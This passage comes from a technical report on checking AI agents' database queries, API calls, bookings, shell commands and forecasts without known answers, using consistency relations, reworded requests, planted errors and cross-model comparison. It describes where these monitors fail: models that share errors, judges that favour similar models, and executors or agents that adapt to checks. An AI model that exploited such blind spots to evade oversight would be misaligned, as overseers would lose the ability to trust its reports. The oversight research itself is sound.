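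If a check fails after an agent has written to the database, withholding the agent's answer does not undo the write. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a language model that reviewed simulated shop agents' work after they had finished. The model rejected 83 of 137 incorrect outcomes and 16 of 92 correct ones. By the time of the review, an agent could already have issued a refund or cancelled an order. The procedure for writes described earlier therefore runs its checks before the commit.

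Retrying is riskier for writes than for reads. On ToolMaze, when a fault affected only the first call, sending every call twice gave 60.4% task success, against 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it repeated actions such as bookings and payments 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. The harness should therefore limit automatic retries to reads, unless a write is known to be safe to repeat.

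### When to ask a person

If two queries both run correctly but interpret the request differently, neither returns a faulty number for the harness to withhold. The harness could decline to answer whenever the request's meaning is uncertain, but it would then leave most questions unanswered. Richardson combined the verdicts of two language models to decide which SQL queries to trust. The system answered 27% of questions, and 24% of those answers were still wrong.

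Asking the user can recover many more answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that letting an agent ask for clarification raised accuracy on the BIRD-Lite benchmark from 22.8% to 74.3%. When the researchers fixed the number of questions, accuracy was 64.9% with two and 88.9% with ten. Few managers would answer ten questions about every request, so the harness has to choose which questions to ask.

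*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) proposes asking about a choice only if changing that choice alone would change the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth 60, 10 and 30, and a pending order has no recorded amount. SQL skips the missing amount, so the total is 100 whether or not pending orders count. To see whether the choice could matter later, AskWise tries possible values for the missing amount.

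| | Missing amount is 0 | Missing amount is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Count all orders | 100 | 150 |
| Count completed orders only | 100 | 100 |

The interpretation matters if the amount is 50. If the user says only completed orders count, the total is 100 in both columns, so nobody needs to look up the amount.

Liang and colleagues compared three approaches in 1,920 simulated conversations. Never asking the user questions led to 580 wrong answers. Asking about everything took four questions per conversation, and 79% of them were irrelevant. AskWise, the third approach, asked about 0.8 questions per conversation and always reached the right answer. However, the simulated users always told the truth, and the correct interpretation was always among the candidates.

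The harness should decide when to ask for clarification, because agents often fail to detect that a request is ambiguous. In *ABISS* (2026), models treated about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. Once they received a relevant reply, their accuracy was within 3 percentage points of their accuracy when given the intended meaning from the start.

The form of the question may matter too. *ARCS* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to choose between meanings and sliders to set values. The shop could use a multiple-choice question about customers who never ordered and a slider for the cut-off date. Asking people to approve the SQL itself is less promising, because *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) leaves open whether users notice when a query runs without an error but is wrong.

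### A decision rule

The harness can choose its response according to what failed.

| What failed | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An exact relation on a read, such as the partition check | Repeat the read once, then withhold the result | Strong for counts, if the fault breaks the relation |
| An exact relation on a write | Roll back before the commit | A later rejection leaves the changes in place, but no experiment here compares the two |
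| A filter name or value that a complete list rules out | Reject the request and show the valid options | Good for filter names; RADAR tested values only together with other checks |
| A learned pattern | Warn the agent and list other tools | Mixed; withholding did almost as well in one test |
| Two queries that interpret the request differently | Ask a person about a case where they differ | Good in simulations, but little evidence from real users |

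Under this rule, the harness would withhold the count of 1,000 Polish customers. It would only ask the overseer about the 800 customers who had never ordered if a second query had included them. When reworded requests return results that don't match as they should, such as the complement that came out 800 short, the failure also belongs in the last row, because the wording may have caused the mismatch.

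## Which silent errors are caught and which pass

The harness can respond to an error only if a check fails. How much an overseer can rely on the checks therefore depends on which errors agents make and which of those errors cause a check to fail.

### How often each error occurs

Before building their detector, Lin and colleagues classified 3,968 wrong queries by hand, which took database experts about 600 hours. GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had written the queries for half the questions in Spider. About 19% of the wrong queries produced an error message, for example by naming a table that doesn't exist. Another 78% were intent errors, which ran normally.

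| What was wrong | Share of intent errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 38.7% | Matches customer numbers with order numbers |
| Condition logic | 18.6% | Leaves out the brackets in "income over 5,000 and in New York or Los Angeles" |
| Grouping | 15.9% | Gives totals per order instead of per customer |
| Choice of columns | 15.7% | Returns a similar column from another table |
| Duplicates | 14.7% | Lists a customer once for each order |
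| Value in a condition | 12.9% | Looks for the date "2024" |
| Sort order | 9.9% | Sorts upwards instead of downwards |
| Row limit | 6.5% | Starts the second page of ten at row 6 |
| Operator | 4.9% | Turns "more than 3" into "3 or more" |
| Aggregate function | 4.5% | Counts order rows instead of adding up quantities |

The shares add up to 142% because a query can contain several mistakes.

The shop's mistake would come under condition logic, because the agent's condition covers only part of what the manager wanted, so the table doesn't show how often agents forget NULLs. They may forget them fairly often, because NULLs caused about two thirds as many differences as joins did in An and Rigger's comparison of unequal queries.

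Both models in Lin and colleagues' count are old, and no newer study seems to give the same breakdown for current models. The closest study is Yan and colleagues' 2026 test of RADAR on data analysis. With RADAR's checks in place, agents chose the wrong data about four times as often as they combined or transformed it wrongly. For newer agents, joins may therefore matter less, and the choice of tables and columns may matter more.

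A query that runs without trouble is no more likely to be right. Richardson tested whether checking that a query ran and returned rows could separate correct queries from wrong ones, and the check did no better than chance.

### Eleven errors and the checks that catch them

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested the check on that kind of error, and "reasoned" means the entry follows from how the check works.

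| Error | Caught by | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored filter | Count identity (measured) | Equivalence proof (reasoned) |
| Wrong value in a condition | List of valid values (reasoned) | Partition check (reasoned) |
| Wrong join | Second query and counterexample search (measured) | Partition check (reasoned) |
| Missing NULLs | Second query and counterexample search (measured); complement of the request (reasoned) | Partition check (reasoned) |
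| Double counting | Count of distinct keys (reasoned) | Count identity, in 21 of 36 cases (measured) |
| Plausible wrong column | Second query that uses another column (reasoned) | Partition check (reasoned) |
| Stale data | Recorded snapshot version (reasoned) | Relations between runs on the same old copy (reasoned) |
| Write outside its scope | Checksums of all other rows and tables (reasoned) | The database's own row count (reasoned) |
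| Misreported result | Comparison with the record (measured) | Partition check (reasoned) |
| Engine fault | NoREC, partition check and similar relations (measured) | Equivalence proof (reasoned) |
| Dishonest executor | Cryptographic proof (reasoned) | Count identity, for at least 97% of answers (measured) |

**Ignored filter.** SilentGuard's original faults included ignored fields and dropped conditions, and few wrong answers passed the identity check. An equivalence prover examines only the query, so it can't detect that the API ignored part of it.

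**Wrong value.** If the agent writes "Poland" where the column contains country codes, the three parts are 0 + 10,000 + 0, and the partition check passes. Checking the value against a list of valid codes would catch that mistake, but not the use of PT (Portugal) instead of PL.

If the agent joins the wrong columns, matching customer 1 with order 1 regardless of who placed it, the database can still split the resulting rows into three parts that add up to the total, so checking the sum misses the error. The tool by An and Rigger found nearly all the known differences that joins or NULLs caused, but it needs a second query without the same mistake.

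Some warning signs can be detected from a single query. *SQLens* (2025) tested 14 of them on queries from BIRD. For one text-to-SQL system, checking for unnecessary joins caught more errors than checking for any other sign, but only 62% of its alarms pointed to real errors, because many unnecessary joins leave the result unchanged. Checking for abnormal results raised 40 alarms, all of them correct.

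**Missing NULLs.** The complement of the request exposed the shop's 800 customers, but no experiment has measured how often this works.

**Double counting.** If the agent joins 3,000 customers to their orders, three each, and sums loyalty points over the 9,000 resulting rows, the total will be three times too high. The partition check still passes because each row belongs to exactly one part. Counting distinct customer numbers exposes the repetition, since there are only 3,000.

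**Wrong column.** An orders table might have separate columns for the order date and the delivery date. If the agent picks the wrong one, any check that starts from its query will use it too. The published recall of SQLHD combines wrong columns with wrong logic, so it doesn't show how often rewording exposes a wrong column.

**Stale data.** The counts in an outdated copy agree with one another, so comparing them does not reveal that the copy is stale. Zhang proposes labeling each saved answer as fresh, possibly stale or undecidable. The harness has to use "undecidable" when nobody recorded which version of the data the answer came from.

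When an agent writes outside its scope, comparing checksums taken before and after the write reveals a change to any row or table they cover. No study in this area has measured how often this would catch such writes.

**Misreported result.** In Jeffries's experiment, language models rejected all the false answers once the record contained the deciding fact.

**Engine fault.** Database testers have found hundreds of bugs with these relations, but they ran millions of queries to do it.

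SilentGuard's check rarely detected a dishonest server whose false answers agreed with each other. A cryptographic proof can detect one because the proof is tied to the table the owner committed to.

The most precise checks on a single query, such as the partition check, mostly find execution errors. Mistakes in joins, conditions and columns, which are far more common in Lin and colleagues' count, usually need a second interpretation of the request. Even then, detection can fail. Lin and colleagues examined 100 of MRSQLGen's failures and found that it often missed an error because it had predicted the wrong error type and reworded an unrelated part of the request. Many of its false alarms came from new mistakes in the follow-up queries.

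### Wrong answers that satisfy every relation

The harness tests the function the agent computes against a set of relations. If the function satisfies them all, it passes, even if it differs from the one the manager wants. Adding relations excludes some wrong functions, but any that satisfy all the relations will still pass.

For the partition check, it is easy to describe a large family of functions that pass. Give each row r a fixed weight w(r), and define the result for a condition p as

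N(p) = Σ w(r), over every row where p is true

Each row belongs to exactly one of the three parts, so the parts add up to the total whatever the weights are. If every weight is 1, N is an ordinary count. If each customer's weight is their number of orders, N overcounts customers who ordered more than once, but the check still passes.

The weights can also be amounts of money. Suppose the manager wants revenue without tax, but the agent adds up prices that include 20% tax.

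| | Polish customers | Other customers | Sum of the parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tax | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| With tax | 36,000 | 84,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Both rows add up, and both satisfy the rule that an extra condition can't increase revenue, provided no order has a negative price. Checking a single known order would distinguish them. If the overseer knows that an order brought in 50 without tax, and the agent's query returns 60 for it, the query is wrong. But a query that wrongly included tax only for foreign customers could pass this test if the known order came from a domestic customer.

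The same problem arises if the server interprets a condition wrongly but consistently. A search for "return" might also match "returned" and "returns". Each record still either matches or doesn't, so the counts add up, which is why SilentGuard's check missed this kind of fault.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a related limit for language models that check each other. Two models judge pairs of claims, and exactly one claim in each pair is true. For example, one claim is that 61 is less than 72, and the other is that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and an overseer can see it without knowing any arithmetic.

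A model could instead accept that 61 is above 72 and reject that 61 is below 72. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. If two models flip the same pair, their answers match just as they would if both models were right.

Suppose both models accept the true claim in a pair and reject the false one. If the other claim were true instead, the same recorded answers would be wrong. A calculation that uses only the answers therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

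Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The contradictions reveal those 6 shared errors, but the other 4 stay hidden. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. They found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors on three datasets. This method reveals less when models are better at avoiding contradictions.

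The shop's complement check worked because the agent left the 800 customers out of both answers. A more consistent agent might decide that they count as active, and answer the question about recent customers with

```
WHERE last_order >= '2025-01-01' OR last_order IS NULL
```

That query returns 7,000 customers, and 7,000 + 3,000 = 10,000. The check would pass even though the agent would be wrong about what the manager wanted. Zhang's framework therefore treats an agent's interpretation of a request as uncertified unless a person confirms it.

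### When two agents make the same mistake

Comparing two agents reveals an intent error only if they don't share it. Engineers use a similar comparison in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating agreement as proof of correctness, so that testers wouldn't have to work out the right answers.

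In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

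Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. The programs came from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the entry tests. At least two of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would be expected on about 115.

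Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made this mistake.

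Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. An overseer who compares agents will therefore catch some errors, but fewer than if the agents' errors were independent.

Studies of language models' answers found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

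Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were.

Adding more judges gains little if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is about

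k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. People can reasonably disagree about some of these sentences, so agreement on a clear database request may be more reliable.

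Current agents still disagree fairly often when they write SQL. *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding errors in text-to-SQL benchmarks, collected queries from four leading agents. All four agreed on 50.3% of the questions, and each pair disagreed on 30% to 37%. *SALUS* takes this as a sign that the agents are not strongly correlated. But the figures don't show how often the agents agreed on a wrong query, which is what an overseer needs to know.

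### What makes shared mistakes rarer

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two agents, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

| First agent wrong | Second agent wrong | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% |
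| 10% | 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.4 | 3.1% |

Here, halving one agent's error rate helps more than reducing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3. For SQL, these percentages are upper limits on undetected errors, since two wrong queries may return different results and so reveal an error.

Using models from different families does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing different families reduced the correlation between the two classifiers from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

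Using different models still works better than using the same model several times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

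Richardson's results for SQL are similar. One method scored queries by how often GPT-4o-mini repeated the same query. Given one correct and one wrong query, this method ranked the correct one higher at most 67.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judges, each did so about 77% of the time. The two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.43, and combining them raised the rate to 82%.

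An overseer can also combine different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* uses signals from a query's structure, its results, and how well the query matches the question. The average correlation was 0.57 between signals of the same kind and 0.08 between signals of different kinds. So after one agent has reviewed a query, checking a count or a known row will probably add more than a second agent's review.

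A clearer request prevents some shared mistakes. Besides the circles, Ron and colleagues traced some joint failures to an ambiguous rule about angles. If the manager states at the start whether "not ordered since 1 January" includes people who have never ordered, neither agent has to guess.

### Planting errors to measure the checks

Dawid–Skene, the standard method for estimating how often agents are wrong from how often they agree, assumes that their errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of shared errors, but on a set of film reviews the true rate was above that limit for most pairs of models.

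A more direct method is to plant errors on purpose and count how many the checks catch:

1. Collect queries that a person has confirmed are correct.
2. Change each one in a known way, for example by removing `OR last_order IS NULL`, joining on the wrong column or deleting DISTINCT.
3. Discard any changed query that is still equivalent to the original, since it contains no error.
4. Run the checks on the changed queries, using a branch if they write data, and count the alarms.
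5. Run the same checks on the unchanged queries to count false alarms.

Suppose the checks catch 150 of 200 planted errors, or 75%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to account for chance in a sample this small, runs from 69% to 80%.

The overseer also needs to know how much of the work that passes is still wrong. Suppose 10% of an agent's jobs are wrong and 5% of correct jobs raise a false alarm. For 1,000 jobs, the expected numbers are:

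| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong jobs | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Correct jobs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All jobs | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 jobs that pass, 25 (2.8%) are wrong. Of the 120 alarms, 75 (62.5%) are real. If the agent got 30% of its jobs wrong, about 10% of the passed work would be wrong, even with the same checks.

The overseer doesn't know in advance how many jobs are wrong, but can estimate it from the alarms. If a is the share of jobs that raise an alarm, the share that are wrong is

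(a − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05)

With alarms on 12% of jobs, this puts the share of wrong jobs at 10%. The estimate assumes that the checks catch 75% of the agent's natural errors. If they catch only 60%, the same alarm rate means that nearly 13% of jobs are wrong, and 5.8% of the passed work is wrong instead of 2.8%.

That could easily happen, because the planted errors may come in the wrong proportions. Suppose half of the 200 were ignored filters, all of which the checks caught, and half were wrong joins, of which they caught 50. If the agent actually makes four wrong joins for every ignored filter, the detection rate is

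0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

The overseer should therefore report the rate for each type of error separately and, if counts are available, weight the types by how often the agent makes them.

People also tend to plant errors they already know about. The checks may do well on those and badly on others, as SilentGuard's checks did badly on new faults. Planted errors are usually single changes, but Lin and colleagues found that natural mistakes often occur together.

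Planting errors in finished queries can also make rewording the request look like a much better check than it is. Suppose the overseer removes `OR last_order IS NULL` from a correct query and then gives the agent a paraphrase of the request. The agent understood the original request, so it returns 3,800 customers. The altered query returns 3,000, so the check catches the planted error. An agent that had really forgotten the customers with no last order would probably have returned 3,000 both times and passed.

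To avoid this, the overseer can plant the misunderstanding in the agent's instructions so that it affects the follow-up queries too. For example, the instructions could tell the agent to ignore customers without an order date. The overseer can also save every natural error found later and run the checks on those. That collection will leave out errors nobody noticed, so it too may make the checks look better than they are.

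## Using the same checks outside databases

So far the agents have worked on databases, where the checks depend on four conditions. To check other work, such as booking flights or editing files, an overseer has to find out which of these conditions still hold.

1. The operations follow known laws. In SQL, the true, false and unknown parts of a table add up to the whole.
2. The harness can reset or copy the state. It can run an UPDATE on a branch and then discard the branch.
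3. Probes, the extra operations that a check needs, are cheap and harmless. Counting rows with a SELECT changes nothing.
4. The executor does not adapt to the check. The executor is whatever carries out the operation, such as a database, a web service or the agent itself, and it has to treat a probe like ordinary work.

Without a known law, the overseer has no relation to test. If the harness can't reset the state, two runs may differ only because they started from different states. An executor that adapts can pass every check and still be wrong, like the server that hid 800 customers from every query.

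### Searching through a web interface

Web APIs resemble databases most closely, since most of them search, filter and sort records. Segura, Parejo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, grouped the relations that such interfaces should satisfy into six patterns. These examples use YouTube:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Sorting by date or by title returns the same videos |
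| Equality | Naming the default order returns the same list as naming no order |
| Subset | Videos from within 20 km are among those from within 50 km |
| Disjoint | No video is in both the 2D and the 3D results |
| Complete | Short, medium and long videos together make up all the videos |
| Difference | Two uploads with different descriptions differ only there, apart from values such as ID numbers |

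The "complete" pattern is a partition check without an unknown part. On Spotify, a search for albums with the word "mended" returned 27. Adding "AND with" to the search returned 1 album and adding "NOT with" returned 25, for a total of 26, so one album was missing.

Paging gives an even simpler relation. Let T(q, s) be the number of results for a query q when the service delivers s results per page. For any two page sizes,

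T(q, s₁) = T(q, s₂)

A Spotify search for "redhouse" returned 21 albums in total with 20 albums per page, but 27 with larger pages. The testers did not know how many albums matched, but at least one total had to be wrong. Spotify confirmed the fault and fixed it within two weeks. An agent that fetched 20 albums at a time would have reported 21, but its harness could have fetched the list again with another page size and compared the album IDs.

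Sorting can lose results too. A YouTube search for "winter pentathlon 1949" returned 15 videos, but returned none when the testers sorted them by date. An agent looking for the newest of these videos would have reported that there weren't any.

Segura and colleagues ran 4,720 tests on Spotify and YouTube and found 11 faults, and the developers or other users confirmed 10 of them. Two of the four conditions held only partly:

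- The testers could not freeze the data. When a test failed, they ran it again and counted the failure only if it recurred.
- Both services limited the number of requests per day. Finding suitable searches took most of the 286 hours of testing, because the testers needed searches with few enough results to compare in full.

They also had to fetch and count the results themselves because YouTube's total was only an estimate. For one search, the total was 3,899, but the service returned 16 videos. A harness that relied on such totals would raise many false alarms.

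In a separate test, the relations caught 302 of 317 faults planted in four smaller APIs. The other 15 affected both runs in the same way, for example by making a service return nothing for every search.

Many APIs should have at least one usable relation. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, 61 of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs allow an exact check. A language model can also propose relations, but *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) reports that many tests fail before they can check the relation, because the server crashes or does not match its documentation.

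### Filters that a service ignores

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested how live commercial services respond to slightly wrong requests. One service searches for people by seniority and company size. All four of these requests returned a success code:

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
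| vp | No limit | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma between the lowest and highest number of employees. A hyphen gives the same count as no limit, so the service must have ignored the filter.

SilentProbe looks for such faults by comparing three requests. Request A uses a valid value for the filter, B uses a slightly altered value, and C leaves the filter out. The tool compares the number of results and the first five records:

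- If B matches A, the service understood the altered value.
- If B matches C, the service ignored the filter.
- If B is empty and A is not, the service treated the altered value as one that matches nothing.
- Any other result means that the service gave the altered value a different meaning.

Li and colleagues sent request C twice to see how much the results changed on their own. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042. They also left out 42 of 135 filters because even a valid value did not change the results.

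In tests on services from 27 vendors, whether a wrong filter value produced an error depended mainly on how the vendor had documented the filter. If the API's formal description included a rule that software could check, such as a list of allowed values, a wrong value produced an error message in all 111 cases. If the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 wrong values failed silently. A gateway in front of the services produced 110 of the 111 error messages, so the experiment mainly shows the value of rules that software can enforce. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway.

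Few filters have such rules; in 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of parameters had one. For the rest, a harness needs to compare the results of requests such as B and C. It often can't send request A, because it doesn't know a valid value either. If B and C match, the overseer should look more closely, although they would also match if every record satisfied the filter.

The probe cannot detect a request that is valid but too broad. Li and colleagues asked agents to find certified pre-owned cars through a service whose documentation mentioned only "used" and "new", although the service also accepted "cpo". In all 23 attempts, the agents made the intent error of searching for "used" and received a plausible list of the wrong cars.

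### Agents that book and file

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses reworded requests to test agents that book flights, schedule meetings, handle support tickets and place orders. The agent may take different steps for each wording, but the end state should be equivalent.

The benchmark has 20 simulated tasks. Gupta ran each with its original wording, with light changes such as synonyms and other date formats, and with heavier changes that added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Half the runs also included faults such as timeouts. Two types of agent attempted every combination twice, which gives

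20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 runs

for each of two models. Another 320 runs tested different types of fault separately, for a total of 1,280.

Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heavier changes. Each figure comes from 160 runs, so the difference is 14 runs. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Both models are old, and some of the rewordings may have made the tasks harder to understand.

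These numbers do not measure how well an overseer could do without the right answer, because Gupta's program checks every task against a known goal. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. Flight AA-500 costs 300 and BA-200 costs 500, so the program checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on AA-500. An overseer who cannot see the prices can only compare the two bookings.

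| Original request | Reworded request | Gupta's program | Comparison of end states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-500 | AA-500 | Both correct | Match |
| AA-500 | BA-200 | Second wrong | Differ |
| BA-200 | BA-200 | Both wrong | Match |

The comparison misses the error in the last row. Gupta does not report how often both runs ended in the same wrong state, so the share of errors the comparison would catch is unknown.

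A simulated airline is easy to reset, but at a real one the second run would buy a second ticket. One compromise is to use temporary seat holds, which the benchmark's tools include. If a real airline offers them, the harness can stop both runs once the seats are held, compare the flights, release one hold and confirm the other. While both holds last, other passengers may be unable to book those seats.

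### When the same request gives different results

An agent's output varies, so two runs may differ for reasons other than the rewording. The overseer should therefore find out how often runs of the same request differ.

Suppose 10 of 100 pairs of identical requests lead to different bookings. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 6% to 17%. If 12 of 100 reworded pairs lead to different bookings, the interval is 7% to 20%, and the overseer can't tell whether rewording matters. If 30 do, the interval is 22% to 40%, so rewording almost certainly matters.

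In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 25 programming tasks. The agents worked on the original code and on versions that behaved the same but had new names, rearranged logic or reordered methods. Results often varied more between runs than between versions. Drăgoi saw no general loss of accuracy but could not rule one out.

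Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three possible verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. To decide whether an update has made an agent worse, the method compares how often the old and new versions break a relation. If the old version's rate is at most ε, the new version's rate has to exceed

ε + δ

by more than chance would explain, where δ is the smallest increase that matters. With ε at 5% and δ at 10%, for example, a new version that broke the relation in 8% of pairs would not count as worse.

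AgentAssay also includes relations for agents, such as idempotence, which means that doing a job twice has the same effect as doing it once. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet should find nothing left to change on a second pass.

To save money, the method stops testing once the evidence is clear enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it needed 22 runs instead of 100. But the experiments included no planted faults that made the agents worse, and every agent kept a success rate of 100%. So the results show that the method can stop early, but not that it would catch a real decline.

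Even 22 runs are too many to check a single booking, so this kind of testing is more useful before an agent goes into service or after an update.

### Shell commands and file edits

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests checks that run just before a shell command or a file edit takes effect. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, such as to copy or delete files.

The command check tests whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether its help text lists the options used. Althoubi tried it on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program-name tests caught half the invalid commands without a false alarm. All the false alarms came from real options that the check failed to find in the help text.

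Most commands from a real agent are probably valid. In a small test with a Claude model, all 42 were. If 20 of 1,000 commands are invalid, the check would catch about 19 and raise 98 false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when its syntax or program name is wrong, and warning about a doubtful option.

This is validation, not metamorphic testing, because the check compares one command with fixed rules and never compares two runs. It also can't detect a valid command with the wrong effect. Consider these three:

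```
find . -name '*.tmp'
find . -name '*.tmp' -delete
find . -delete -name '*.tmp'
```

The first command lists the temporary files in a folder and its subfolders, and the second deletes them. The third deletes everything in the folder, because `find` runs the delete instruction before it checks the names. All three have valid syntax and options. Differential execution would expose the mistake if the harness ran the third command on a copy of the folder and compared the deleted files with the list from the first.

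An agent's edit can go wrong if the file changes after the agent reads it. If someone adds a line near the top, "replace lines 40 to 52" applies to the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message when the text had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, although many failed with an error because the text no longer matched.

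Althoubi's own edit method works in four steps:

1. It refuses the edit if the quoted text is too short to identify a place.
2. It looks for the same text, ignoring differences in spacing if necessary, and makes the edit if there is a single match.
3. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match with a similarity of at least 0.90 that beats the next best by at least 0.20.
4. In all other cases, it refuses.

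This method changed the wrong place only once in 8,320 trials, but it refused many edits it could have made. On altered files, it successfully applied 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a more permissive method that put 2.3% in the wrong place.

The edit method is also validation, since it compares the quoted text with the current file, but the experiment suggests a metamorphic relation. The harness could add a blank line at the top of a copy of the file, apply the edit there and remove the blank line, and the result should match the original file after the same edit. An edit by line number will usually fail this test even if its line numbers are still correct, so a failure shows only that the edit depends on the file staying unchanged.

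Althoubi assumes that the agent may make mistakes but does not try to get around the check. For an agent that might try to, Althoubi recommends a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a command can reach.

### Chess positions and forecasts

Some judgements are too difficult for anyone to verify directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. The program rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Even a beginner can see that some positions must have the same rating, for example when turning the board makes no difference to the game.

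| Relation | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Ratings differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a real game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. At least one estimate was badly wrong, and in this case the recommended move was a blunder.

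Chess meets all four conditions, but the ratings are estimates, so the overseer has to choose how large a difference counts as a failure. A fifth of the turned boards fail with a limit of 0.05, and about 180 of 200,000 fail with a limit of 0.5.

Forecasts have to obey the laws of probability. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In a simplified example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a candidate will win and a 50% chance that the candidate will not. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate does not. Someone who sold it both tickets would receive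 $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents.

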